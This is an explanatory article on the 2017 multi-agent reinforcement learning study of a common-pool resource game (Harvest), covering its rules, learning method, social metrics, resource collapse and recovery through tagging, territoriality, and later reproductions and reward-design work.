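# The 2017 reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation by Perolat and colleagues

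## What is the commons problem, and how does the game model it?

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a computer game to study how self-interested users treat a shared resource. Twelve software agents move about a simulated orchard and collect apples, which regrow only where other apples still stand. The agents start without a strategy, and each learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts toward the actions that have brought the most reward. In the main experiment the agents first stripped the orchard and later recovered by knocking one another out of play. Five of the six researchers worked at Google's DeepMind and one at the University of Liverpool, and they presented the work at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December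 2017. Researchers still use the game, usually under the name Harvest. For example, Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained agents on it to study how reputations spread.

### The commons problem

Fisheries, groundwater basins, grazing land and irrigation systems are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep users out and that each unit one user takes leaves less for the others. It is also hard to keep people from using a weather forecast, but their use doesn't leave less for others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described exclusion from a common-pool resource as costly but not impossible in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). Perolat and colleagues call exclusion "difficult or impossible". Ostrom's wording fits their game better, because some of their agents learn to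 keep others out.

Ostrom also distinguished the stock of a resource from its flow. The stock is what remains unharvested, such as the fish in the sea or the apples in the orchard, and the flow is what regrows from it. Users can keep harvesting indefinitely as long as they take, on average, no more than regrows. If they take more, they shrink the stock, which reduces later regrowth.

The best-known account of why users do this anyway is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) pictured a pasture under open access, with no rule on who may harvest or how much. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone who uses the pasture. So each herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought that such a pasture might do well enough for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept people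 and cattle below the number the land could support, but that ruin would come once society became stable.

Suppose, for illustration, that twelve users share a resource, and that taking one extra unit gains the taker 1 but does damage of 3, spread evenly over all twelve. The taker bears 0.25 of the damage and comes out 0.75 ahead. This is true whatever the other eleven do, so game theory calls taking the extra unit a dominant choice. But if all twelve each take an extra unit, each gains 1 and bears 12 × 0.25 = 3, a net loss of 2. All twelve would be better off if everyone held back, but a user who held back alone would give up a gain of 1 to avoid damage of 0.25. "Everyone takes" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

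Ostrom documented communities that avoid this outcome. She found that user-managed resources more often than not do better than standard theories predict, according to *Economic governance* (2009), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of her Nobel prize. By 2017, experimenters were studying such behavior in real-time games where people steer a figure around a shared resource. Standard game theory cannot solve games of that complexity, so Perolat and colleagues used learning agents to make predictions. They presented their model as making different simplifications from game theory, not as being more realistic.

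### The rules of the Commons Game

The Commons Game takes place on a two-dimensional grid that holds walls, agents and apples. At each time step, all agents act at once, and each chooses one of eight actions: move forward, backward, left or right; turn left or right; fire a beam; or stand still. An agent collects an apple by moving onto it and receives a reward of 1, which is the only reward in the game.

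Each agent sees only part of the orchard, a window of 20 by 21 squares that reaches 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side and turns with the agent. It sees itself in blue and every other agent in red, so it cannot tell the others apart. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, uses only the current view, so the agent cannot remember who emptied a patch.

An agent can act directly on another only by tagging it with the beam, which is 5 squares wide and removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent loses any reward, but the tagged agent misses time harvesting and the tagger spends time chasing and aiming. In comparable laboratory games, people could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues argue that tagging is more realistic because it affects what happens within the game and not just the scores. A NIPS (2017) reviewer could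 not see why it was more realistic and not simply a different set of incentives. The objection seems fair. Unlike a fine, tagging stops a rival from harvesting and leaves its apples to others, so a tagger can profit at once even if nobody changes their behavior as a result.

Perolat and colleagues give the beam's length as 20 squares in their appendix, which is as far as an agent can see ahead, but as 10 squares in the caption to their main learning curves. They may have used a shorter beam for that one experiment, or one of the numbers may be a mistake.

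The paper is also inconsistent about episode length, which is 1,000 steps in the game description and the appendix but 1,100 for an episode mentioned in the results. The orchard resets at the end of each episode, so only what the agents have learned carries over. The researchers designed the large open map, used for the main experiment, so that one agent could not strip it alone but several agents harvesting together easily could.

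The regrowth rule makes the orchard fragile. At each step, the chance that an empty apple spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples are within a radius of 2 squares.

| Apples within radius 2 | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait at that spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The average wait is 1 divided by the chance, provided that the number of apples nearby stays the same.

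Now take a small patch of five apple spots in the shape of a plus sign, far from any other apples. All five spots lie within 2 squares of one another, so every apple left in the patch counts toward the regrowth of every empty spot. As agents thin the patch, its flow changes like this:

| Apples standing | Empty spots | Chance per empty spot | Expected new apples per step | Average wait for the next apple in the patch |
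|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 steps |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 34 steps |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 25 steps |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | never |

The patch yields the most when three apples are left on it. An agent that kept it at three could collect about 100 apples in a 1,000-step episode, while an agent that ate the whole patch at once would get five. Dropping from three apples to two cuts the yield by 70 percent. The patch can still recover from two apples or one, though slowly. Once the last apple is gone, nothing can regrow for the rest of the episode.

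Later versions of the game keep this principle but change the numbers. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such games built for speed, sets the chance of regrowth per step at 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one. With one apple nearby, regrowth in an empty spot therefore takes 1,000 steps on average instead of 100. Numerical results from the newer versions do not carry over directly to the original.

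### How the agents learn

The Commons Game is a partially observable Markov game. A Markov game has a set of states, which here are the possible arrangements of the orchard. In each state, every player picks an action, and the state and actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the past affects what happens next only through the present state. If a patch has three apples, for example, regrowth does not depend on how it came to have three. "Partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the state. The game is also general-sum: one player's gain need not be another's loss, so the group as a whole can do well or badly.

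Each agent *i* learns to maximize the expected discounted sum of its own rewards,

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^i_t\right]$$

where $r^i_t$ is its reward at step *t* and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. An apple 10 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 of an apple now, and an apple 100 steps away about 0.37.

These numbers reproduce Hardin's problem in the five-spot patch. Suppose one apple is left. An agent with the patch to itself could leave that apple and collect 0.04 apples per step, worth about 0.04 / 0.01 = 4 apples at this discount, while eating it would bring only 1. But if twelve agents shared the harvest equally, each share would be worth about 0.33 apples, so an agent would gain more by eating the last apple. The agents do not calculate these values and have to learn by trial what each choice brings.

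They do so by deep Q-learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method for video games, and Perolat and colleagues used a 2015 version of it. For each view *o* and action *a*, the agent has an estimate *Q(o, a)* of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action now and the best-rated actions afterward. Say the action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new view *o′*. The agent then has a better-informed figure to compare with its estimate:

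$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(o', b)$$

This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action *b* in the new view. The agent moves its old estimate part of the way toward this target. If it had rated "step forward" at 2.0, then collected an apple and found itself in a view whose best action it rates at 1.5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485. Correcting a tenth of the error raises the estimate to about 2.05. Over many such corrections, the value of an apple spreads back to the moves that lead toward it. (Perolat and colleagues leave the discount out of the error formula that they print, presumably by oversight, since they give it elsewhere.)

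There are too many possible views to store an estimate for each, so a neural network takes the view as input and computes an estimate for each of the eight actions. It has two hidden layers of 32 units each, which was small even by the standards of the time. The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues had 256 units in its last hidden layer alone. One NIPS reviewer thought the game was simple enough for a linear method.

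During training, each agent acts at random with a probability that falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.1, so that it can discover actions better than the one it currently rates highest. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. At the end of training, a tenth of its choices are still random draws from the eight actions, so it fires the beam at random in about 1 step out of 80.

Perolat and colleagues trained all the agents at the same time as independent learners. Each agent learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Early in training, an agent that leaves three apples standing has a fair chance of finding them again, because its neighbors wander at random. Later, the neighbors head straight for such patches, so the same restraint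 earns nothing and the agent's earlier estimates are out of date. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), methods for a single learner suffice if the other agents are not learning, but lose their mathematical guarantees if they are. A later survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adds that independent learners may never settle on stable behavior, though they often perform acceptably in practice.

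Perolat and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They wanted to describe what happens when such learners meet rather than find the best learning rule, so the instability is part of what they study. However, it means that the agents are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

### Four measures of the group

An agent's return is the number of apples it collects in one episode. One agent can collect many apples while the apple stock collapses, so Perolat and colleagues evaluate the group with four social outcome metrics: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. An invented episode with *N* = 3 agents and *T* = 100 steps shows how they work.

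| Agent | Steps at which it collects an apple | Return | Steps in time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5, 10, 15 | 3 | 25 |
| C | 90 | 1 | 25 |

The formulas below are for a single episode; Perolat and colleagues use expected values. Efficiency is the group's total return divided by the number of steps:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i R^i}{T} = \frac{6+3+1}{100} = 0.1$$

However, Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency in words as an average over players, which would be 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 here. The two versions differ only by a constant factor as long as the number of agents and steps stays fixed, so a curve of efficiency over training has the same shape in both. But a value computed with the formula is far from the number of apples per agent.

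Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that compares the returns of every pair of agents:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i} = 1 - \frac{20}{60} \approx 0.67$$

The differences between the pairs are 3, 5 and 2, and the double sum counts each twice, which gives 20. Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same number of apples. If one agent out of twelve takes everything, equality is 1/12.

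Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i = \frac{35 + 10 + 90}{3} = 45$$

Here $t^i$ is the average step at which agent *i* receives a reward. A group that harvests evenly through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and a group that strips the orchard early scores much less. The formula gives every agent the same weight, however few apples it collects. In the example, C's single late apple raises the figure to 45, while the average over all ten apples is 33. The formula also doesn't measure the stock itself. Guo and colleagues instead count the apples that remain on the map, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "sustainable".

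Peace starts from the total number of agent-steps, *N* × *T*, subtracts the steps that agents spend in time-out, and divides by the length of the episode:

$$P = \frac{NT - \text{steps in time-out}}{T} = \frac{300 - 50}{100} = 2.5$$

Peace is the average number of agents in play, so beams that miss do not lower it. With twelve agents, a value of 12 means that nobody was hit, and a value of 9 means that on average three agents were out of the game. When peace falls, fewer agents are drawing on the stock.

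## How did the agents exhaust the resource, and how did they recover?

### One agent alone

In their first reported experiment, Perolat and colleagues placed a single agent on a small map. An agent that moves at random on this map sometimes eats every apple, but the trained agent learned to avoid this. Its return rose over training, and it ended close to the best possible policy for the map, which harvests efficiently and keeps the apples growing.

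A lone agent has good reason to spare apples, since nobody else can take them. Its success also makes it less likely that the group exhausted the apples because deep Q-learning could not connect a spared apple with the apples that later grow beside it. If that were the cause, the lone agent should have had trouble too.

### Twelve agents together

On the large open map, training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity. They tracked all four group measures but used efficiency, sustainability and peace to tell the phases apart.

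The naïvety phase lasts for about the first 900 episodes. The agents begin by acting at random and eat apples only when they happen to step on them. They harvest so poorly that apples stay plentiful for the whole episode, and efficiency is close to its highest value. The agents then learn to head for denser patches, so sustainability, the average step at which they collect their apples, falls steadily.

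Peace rises during this phase because the agents tag one another less. Perolat and colleagues explain that the agents find no benefit in tagging and quickly learn not to do it. The training schedule probably also accounts for part of the rise. Random choices alone make an agent fire its tagging beam on one step in eight at the start of training, but on only one in 80 at the end. Accidental hits would therefore become rarer even if the agents learned nothing about the beam.

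The tragedy begins around episode 900. By then, all twelve agents harvest as fast as they can, and the apples have no time to regrow. Sustainability drops sharply, and then efficiency falls too. In a video recorded after 1,100 episodes of training, the agents have emptied the map by about step 500, less than halfway through the episode, and no apples can grow for the rest of it. At the low point, the agents harvest less than half as much per episode as they did when they moved randomly at the start of training.

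The group collected fewer apples because each agent had become better at finding and reaching them. In single-agent learning, a fall like this would suggest a problem with the training. Perolat and colleagues conclude that in games with mixed incentives, an agent's reward curve alone can't show whether it is learning.

Recovery starts around episode 1,500. Once apples are scarce, an agent can gain by tagging a rival and eating the apples the rival would have taken. The agents first discover this when very few apples are left, then learn to tag when apples are more and more plentiful. Peace declines steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climb until they slightly exceed their levels from before the tragedy. In a video from after 3,900 episodes, the stock of apples lasts the whole episode.

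### Why more conflict could mean more apples

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a fall in the number of active agents. Each hit takes an agent out of play for 25 steps, so frequent tagging lowers the effective population, which the peace metric measures.

In a hypothetical 1,000-step episode, twelve agents have 12,000 agent-steps between them. If each agent scores 10 hits, and each hit removes its target for 25 steps, the group loses 120 × 25 = 3,000 agent-steps, leaving an average of nine agents in play. At 20 hits each, the average falls to six.

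Suppose that the orchard regrows at most 1 apple per step, and that each agent in play eats 0.1 apples per step while apples are plentiful. Twelve agents eat 1.2 apples per step, more than the orchard can replace. The stock shrinks, the thinner stock regrows more slowly, and the orchard collapses. If it is empty by step 500, the group has collected at most 600 apples. If a quarter of the agents are out of the game on average, the other nine eat only 0.9 apples per step, which the orchard can replace, so the group collects 900 apples over the full episode.

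To check that tagging was responsible, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the beam disabled. Sustainability ended considerably lower than in the main experiment, and the agents frequently emptied the orchard before the end of the episode. This is good evidence that tagging mattered, but it doesn't show how. Disabling the beam keeps all twelve agents in the game, but it also removes deterrence and territory, either of which could have protected the apples. Agents may learn to stay away from patches where others are likely to tag them, and an agent that can drive rivals off a patch has a reason to leave some apples there.

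Later researchers explain the recovery differently. Wu attributes it to excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, write that mature agents adopt harvesting strategies that balance immediate reward against preserving the commons. The group measures don't show how fast an agent harvests while it is in play, so they can't settle the question.

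The resource probably recovered mainly because fewer agents were harvesting it. The open map is designed so that a single agent cannot strip it, so below some number of harvesters the resource must survive even without tagging. Deterrence fits the evidence less well. If the agents had mainly learned to hold back for fear of the beam, hits should have become rarer over time, but they became more common.

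However, Perolat and colleagues do not report how many agents the map can support, or any run with fewer agents and no beam. An even better test than such a run would be to remove agents at random, for 25 steps at a time, as often as tagging removed them in the mature phase. The population would then be just as small, but no agent could defend a patch or scare off a rival. If the harvest recovered equally well, the smaller number of harvesters would be enough to explain the recovery.

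### Attempts to reproduce the recovery

Two of the paper's three NIPS reviewers asked for the source code. One of them also asked how many training runs the main curves average and what the shading around them means. The published caption includes neither detail, which makes it hard to judge how reliably the recovery occurred.

Other researchers have since rebuilt the game. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, for example, released an open-source version in 2019, which Wu built on. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the collapse and later recovery with deep Q-learning, the original paper's method, though they show only one run. They then trained agents on the same apple rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which belongs to a family of methods that researchers in this field now mostly prefer. These agents exhausted the apples and never recovered, even with prolonged training and under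 a range of settings.

A PPO agent adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, whereas a Q-learning agent chooses actions by their estimated values. After playing for a while, the PPO agent compares the rewards it received with those it had predicted, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely. The method, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), also removes the incentive for very large changes in one update. Caftory and colleagues used a limit of 20 percent, so if an action's probability is 0.10, raising it above 0.12 in one update brings no further benefit.

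PPO agents then discard the experience they have just used. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) explains that data from an older policy would bias the next update. Deep Q-learning agents keep a large store of past steps and learn from random samples of it, a technique called experience replay.

Caftory and colleagues suspect that this difference matters. Once every PPO agent harvests greedily, its new experience comes only from depleted orchards, which gives it no evidence that a different policy could earn more reward. An agent that stores older steps may still be learning from a time when patches were healthy.

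In support, they cite a finding that replay can help PPO when rewards are rare. It comes from *Rewarded Region Replay (R3) for Policy Learning with Discrete Action Space* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2024), which they list in their references under a different title and different authors. Li, Ma and Wang let PPO agents relearn from their past successes. On a task where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, this method did better than ordinary PPO, and its advantage grew with the difficulty of the task.

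This is weak support for the conjecture, because Li and colleagues tested one agent at a time in worlds whose rules stayed fixed, so actions that had worked before would still work. In the Commons Game, an old success may depend on how the other eleven agents used to behave, so replaying it could mislead an agent as easily as help it.

Wu provides evidence against a simple split between the two methods. In one experiment, ten deep Q-learning agents played a version of Harvest with a time-out beam and no reward except apples. Their average return peaked early in training at about 67 apples, then fell to about 50, and sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. These figures are averages over ten runs. The agents did not recover in 10,000 episodes, more than twice as many as in the last video from 2017. This was not an exact repeat, because the agents had a smaller field of view and the network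 and map were different. But it shows that deep Q-learning and a time-out beam are not enough to guarantee a recovery.

Exploration might explain the PPO result instead. The Q-learning agents of 2017 never entirely stopped firing at random, so they could still discover that tagging had become useful once apples ran short. PPO sets no minimum rate of random actions, so an agent that learned early on that tagging was useless could almost stop trying it. Caftory and colleagues rewarded their PPO agents for varied behavior, but cut that reward to a tenth of its initial size over training.

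Researchers could test these explanations by training four groups on the same map: Q-learning with a large store of past steps, Q-learning with a very small one, ordinary PPO, and PPO with a large store. If replay explains the recovery, both groups with a large store should recover and the other two should not. A fifth group, using ordinary PPO but with a tenth of its actions chosen at random, would test whether exploration explains it. Each group would need many runs, since Caftory and colleagues show only one Q-learning run.

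### Learning a reward from whole episodes

Caftory and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent the tragedy. Their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, keeps PPO but replaces the apple reward with one that a neural network learns.

After each episode, a program scores the whole group on a chosen measure, such as efficiency. It then compares pairs of episodes and marks the one with the higher score as better. The network takes one agent's view and action as input and computes a reward for that step. Let $s_x$ be the sum of the computed rewards over episode *x*, and $s_y$ the sum over episode *y*. The network's predicted probability that *x* is the better episode is

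$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

With sums of 12 and 10, for example, the probability is about 0.88. If *y* was the better episode, training lowers the rewards for the steps in *x* and raises those for the steps in *y*. Pairs with a large difference in score count for more. Over many comparisons, steps typical of good episodes come to receive higher rewards than steps typical of bad ones. All agents share this network, but each trains its own policy on the rewards the network computes from that agent's view.

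The researchers tried two versions. The first adds up the steps of all agents in an episode before comparing. The second compares single agents' records and labels each by how well the agent's whole group did, even if that agent behaved badly.

Over five runs of each version, agents in both escaped the tragedy of the commons, and neither version was consistently better. In the version that adds up all agents' steps, the network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbors, although no one had programmed the regrowth rule into it. In the other version, Caftory and colleagues found no such significant difference, yet the agents still did well. Penalizing agents for eating isolated apples is therefore apparently not the only way the learned reward can work.

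The method can also optimize for two goals at once. When the researchers scored episodes on efficiency alone, equality steadily worsened in the version that compares single agents. When they multiplied efficiency by equality, both versions ended with high equality, although the tragedy of the commons first became more severe. With other pairs of goals, the second measure also improved and efficiency did not fall.

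These results show that PPO agents can learn to harvest sustainably if their rewards favor it. They don't test the replay conjecture, because the method both keeps a store of past episodes and changes what the agents maximize, and either change could be responsible. They also don't explain how self-interested agents might recover, because the PPO agents no longer learn from the apples they collect.

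Caftory and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They tested it on one game, with agents that all had the same abilities. A program with access to the complete episode made every comparison, and its judgments were always consistent, whereas those of human judges would not be. Someone has to choose the measure in advance and retrain the network for each new measure.

### Harvest as a test of reward design

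Researchers have since used the game to test changes to agents' rewards. In an early example, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) made agents lose reward when they had recently collected less than others, or more. They also replaced time-outs with fines that took 50 points from the target and 1 from the sender. Agents without inequity aversion failed to cooperate, but this isn't evidence against the 2017 recovery, because fines, unlike time-outs, don't remove harvesters from play. Even one agent among five that lost reward for falling behind could keep the apples from running out by fining neighbors that overharvested, though the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

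A recent example, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), drops the assumption that agents can see one another's rewards. Each agent learns what earns it reward and uses this to estimate how well the others are doing. In a seven-agent version of Harvest with the same fines, agents that valued others' estimated gains earned twice the total return of ordinary PPO agents and ate their apples four times as late on average. Agents that valued others' gains and could see the true rewards did better still. But inequity-averse agents that could see the true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and finished with an average group total of −1,935.

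## When did agents take over territory, and who gained from it?

### Why a sole owner conserves

Economists had attributed overharvesting to the lack of exclusion before Hardin wrote about the commons. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, traces this explanation to two papers on fisheries. H. Scott Gordon argued in 1954 that open access was the root of the problem, and Anthony Scott pointed out in 1955 that a single owner with the right to keep others out would solve it.

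Suppose a boat costs 10 to run for a season. Three boats land fish worth 48 in total, four land 56, and either five or six land 60. A sole owner would run three boats and keep 48 − 30 = 18, because a fourth would add only 8 to the catch. Under open access, someone else owns the fourth boat and joins because they expect an equal share of the catch, 56 / 4 = 14. Boats keep joining until six land fish worth 60 at a cost of 60, leaving no surplus.

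One user's restraint doesn't help, because the others take whatever that user leaves. Karpoff quotes two US government biologists who described this problem in Alaska's fisheries in 1919. They wrote that a canner's competitors would "thankfully accept and place in cans" any fish he spared for spawning.

Perolat and colleagues argue that an agent that can keep others away from a resource has a reason not to deplete it, because that agent alone benefits from future growth. Exclusion doesn't have to be complete. In the five-spot patch, the last apple is worth about four times as much spared as eaten, so an agent does better by sparing it if it expects to collect more than a quarter of what regrows. An agent that shares the patch equally with two others should therefore leave the apple, while one that shares it equally with four others should eat it.

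In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of group size in a later version of Harvest. They trained PPO agents while increasing the group from one agent to seven. The total harvest was highest with a single agent. Groups of two to four still did well in all five training runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven agents. The close match with the five-spot patch is partly coincidence, since the later version has different patches and slower regrowth.

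### One tagger among twelve agents

Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent in a group could learn to behave like an owner. They used the large open map, which has no walls around its apples. They write that they had to give one agent an advantage to make exclusion possible, so they let only one of the twelve agents use the tagging beam.

The tagger learned to control a territory. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the other agents, tagged those that entered, and generally kept a healthy stock of apples there. In one video, it guards a region in the lower left corner. The other eleven agents had most of the map but generally depleted it, and they collected fewer apples than the tagger. Perolat and colleagues attribute this difference to the eleven agents not harvesting sustainably.

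Nobody programmed the tagger to hold territory, and its only reward came from apples, so it learned the territorial behavior. But the experimenters made it the only agent that could tag, so the result shows how an agent can use a monopoly on tagging but does not show how an agent might gain one.

The researchers measured each agent's range by how much its position varied. The difference in range is weak evidence of territory by itself, because agents whose patches are empty have to travel to find apples. The other eleven might have roamed widely even if nobody had chased them. The healthy stock of apples inside the tagger's area is better evidence that it kept the others out.

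Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, gave some agents a smaller advantage. In their version of Harvest, all ten agents could tag, but five had a wider beam. When apples were the only reward, peace was low and the agents with the wider beam tagged more effectively. Making the agents averse to unequal rewards raised returns, peace and sustainability, but it also widened the gaps between the two types of agent.

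### Walls and inequality

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and changed the map. They built four maps with separate regions of apples and varied how easily an agent could defend a region. Three of the maps have the same number and arrangement of apples and differ only in their walls. The fourth also has single-entrance regions, but the apples in its top left region are closer together and therefore regrow faster.

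| Map | Entrances to each region | Did inequality emerge? | What happened to the early leader's advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One | Yes | It faded |
| One richer region | One | Yes | It lasted |
| Several entrances | Three | No | There was none |
| No walls | Open on all sides | No | There was none |

Returns were more unequal where exclusion was easier. An agent can watch a single entrance from inside its region, but with three entrances, a rival can come in through one while the agent guards another. If four agents each held one of the orchard's four regions and collected the same number of apples, while the other eight got nothing, equality would be 4/12, or about 0.33.

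A low equality score doesn't show whether the same agents win every time. If twelve agents took turns, with a different one collecting every apple in each episode, equality would be 1/12 in each episode, yet after twelve episodes all of them would have collected about the same number. To check whether the early winners kept winning, Perolat and colleagues picked the agent that had done best on each map in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its rewards through the rest of training.

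On both single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn to exclude the others gained an advantage, but it lasted only on the map with a richer region, where the others never caught up. In their appendix, Perolat and colleagues call this lead "persistent" and the lead on the basic map "transient". In the main text, they write that the first agent could take most of the rewards "for a long time", which gives the impression that its advantage lasted on both maps.

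Perolat and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the layout of the maps may. When all four regions are equally productive, a second agent can catch up by learning to defend another region. When one region is richer, an agent that learns to defend a poorer one still earns less than the agent that holds the richest. The evidence for this is thin because the published curves show only one leading agent per map. That agent was chosen for its early success, so it necessarily does well in the first 1,000 episodes, and only the later episodes can show whether its advantage lasted.

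It is also unclear whether the walls helped the group as a whole. Perolat and colleagues conclude that sustainable harvesting emerges more readily in privatized areas, but for the walled maps they report equality and individual rewards, not the group's efficiency or sustainability. If a few agents harvest their regions carefully while the rest get little or nothing, the group's total harvest could be higher or lower than on the map with no walls.

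Later researchers turned the walled maps into a standard test. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, a collection of multi-agent games, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) included a version of Harvest with rooms that a single agent can defend. They explain that defending a room turns a hard group problem into several easier single-agent problems. In another version, two agents are needed to defend a room, so each has to rely on its partner to guard an entrance and not to overharvest.

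Agapiou and colleagues point out that agents could in principle take turns harvesting instead of excluding each other, which might produce just as many apples with less inequality. They had never seen agents learn to do this without help, and they thought it would require considerable trust. Their main score also wouldn't reward the greater equality, since it only averages the returns of the agents under test.

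### How to read a Schelling diagram

To find out what the agents could gain from tagging, Perolat and colleagues used a type of graph from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), Schelling studied situations in which many people each choose between two options, such as wearing a helmet or not. He assumed that everyone faces the same payoffs, which depend only on how many others choose each option.

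Suppose four agents share an orchard, and each can harvest fast or hold back. The table gives invented returns for one of them.

| Other agents holding back | Return from harvesting fast | Return from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 |

A Schelling diagram plots the two columns of returns as curves. In this example both curves rise, so each agent is better off when more of the others hold back. But the curve for harvesting fast is higher everywhere, so harvesting fast is the dominant choice. Hughes and colleagues describe such a gap as a pressure on the number of cooperators, which is always downward here because any agent that is holding back can gain by switching. In the only Nash equilibrium, all four agents harvest fast and get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if they all held back.

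A third curve shows the group's average return. For example, if one agent holds back and gets 1 while the three fast agents get 5 each, the average is 16 / 4 = 4.

| Agents holding back | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 5 |

The group does best when three agents hold back and one doesn't. But the fast agent then gets 11 and the others only 4 each, less than if all four held back. Schelling noted that a group in this position has to decide who holds back. It can also share the gain, for example by taking turns or having the winners compensate the others.

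### The choice to tag

Perolat and colleagues drew these diagrams for agents with and without the beam. They used simulations to estimate the average return of taggers and non-taggers in groups with different numbers of each, and repeated the estimates at several points in training.

After 500 episodes, each additional non-tagger lowered the returns of both taggers and non-taggers, probably because fewer agents were in time-out and more were competing for the same apples. In the main experiment, agents at this stage were learning not to tag. If the same pattern held there, each agent that stopped tagging made the others slightly worse off.

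After 3,000 episodes, taggers did better than non-taggers however many there were of each. Perolat and colleagues conclude that tagging is dominant and that the Nash equilibrium is for all twelve agents to tag. But the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, though a NIPS reviewer of the paper thought it looked higher with six non-taggers. Either way, the group did best with a mixture that agents pursuing their own returns would not maintain.

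All twelve agents could tag in the main experiment, so even after its recovery, the mature group corresponds to the equilibrium and not to the group's best outcome. Tagging helped to preserve the apples, but the diagram suggests that the agents tagged more than was good for the group. Each hit reduces harvesting time, even when apples are plentiful.

Beyond five non-taggers, each additional one raised the taggers' returns and lowered the other non-taggers' returns. Perolat and colleagues don't give a reason, but their experiment with a single tagger suggests one. When an agent loses its beam, the remaining taggers have one fewer rival that can knock them out of their territories. The agent can no longer defend a territory, so it has to join the non-taggers in the undefended part of the orchard. One more harvester there means fewer apples for each and a greater risk that the last apples disappear.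 In the single-tagger experiment, a near-extreme case, eleven agents depleted the area outside one defended territory.

The argument that tagging is dominant needs a small correction. Perolat and colleagues compare taggers and non-taggers in the same group, but a tagger that gives up its beam adds one to the number of non-taggers. If there are seven non-taggers, the right comparison is between a tagger's return in that group and a non-tagger's return in a group with eight. Past five non-taggers, this correction strengthens the case for tagging, because non-taggers' returns fall as their number grows. With fewer non-taggers, the conclusion could change if the two types had similar returns and non-taggers' returns rose steeply with their number.

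It is not very surprising that agents benefit from tagging. Perolat and colleagues describe the two groups in their appendix as agents that can tag and agents that can't. An agent that can tag can always choose not to, so if it has learned well, it should do at least as well as one that can't, as long as the other agents behave the same way in both cases.

### What the two-choice game leaves out

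The diagrams reduce the Commons Game to a single choice between two complete policies. In the game itself, an agent makes up to 1,000 choices per episode about where to go, which apples to leave and whom to tag. Perolat and colleagues also drew diagrams for other pairs, such as fast and slow agents, agents with higher and lower discounts, and agents with large and small neural networks, but each diagram describes only the pair they chose.

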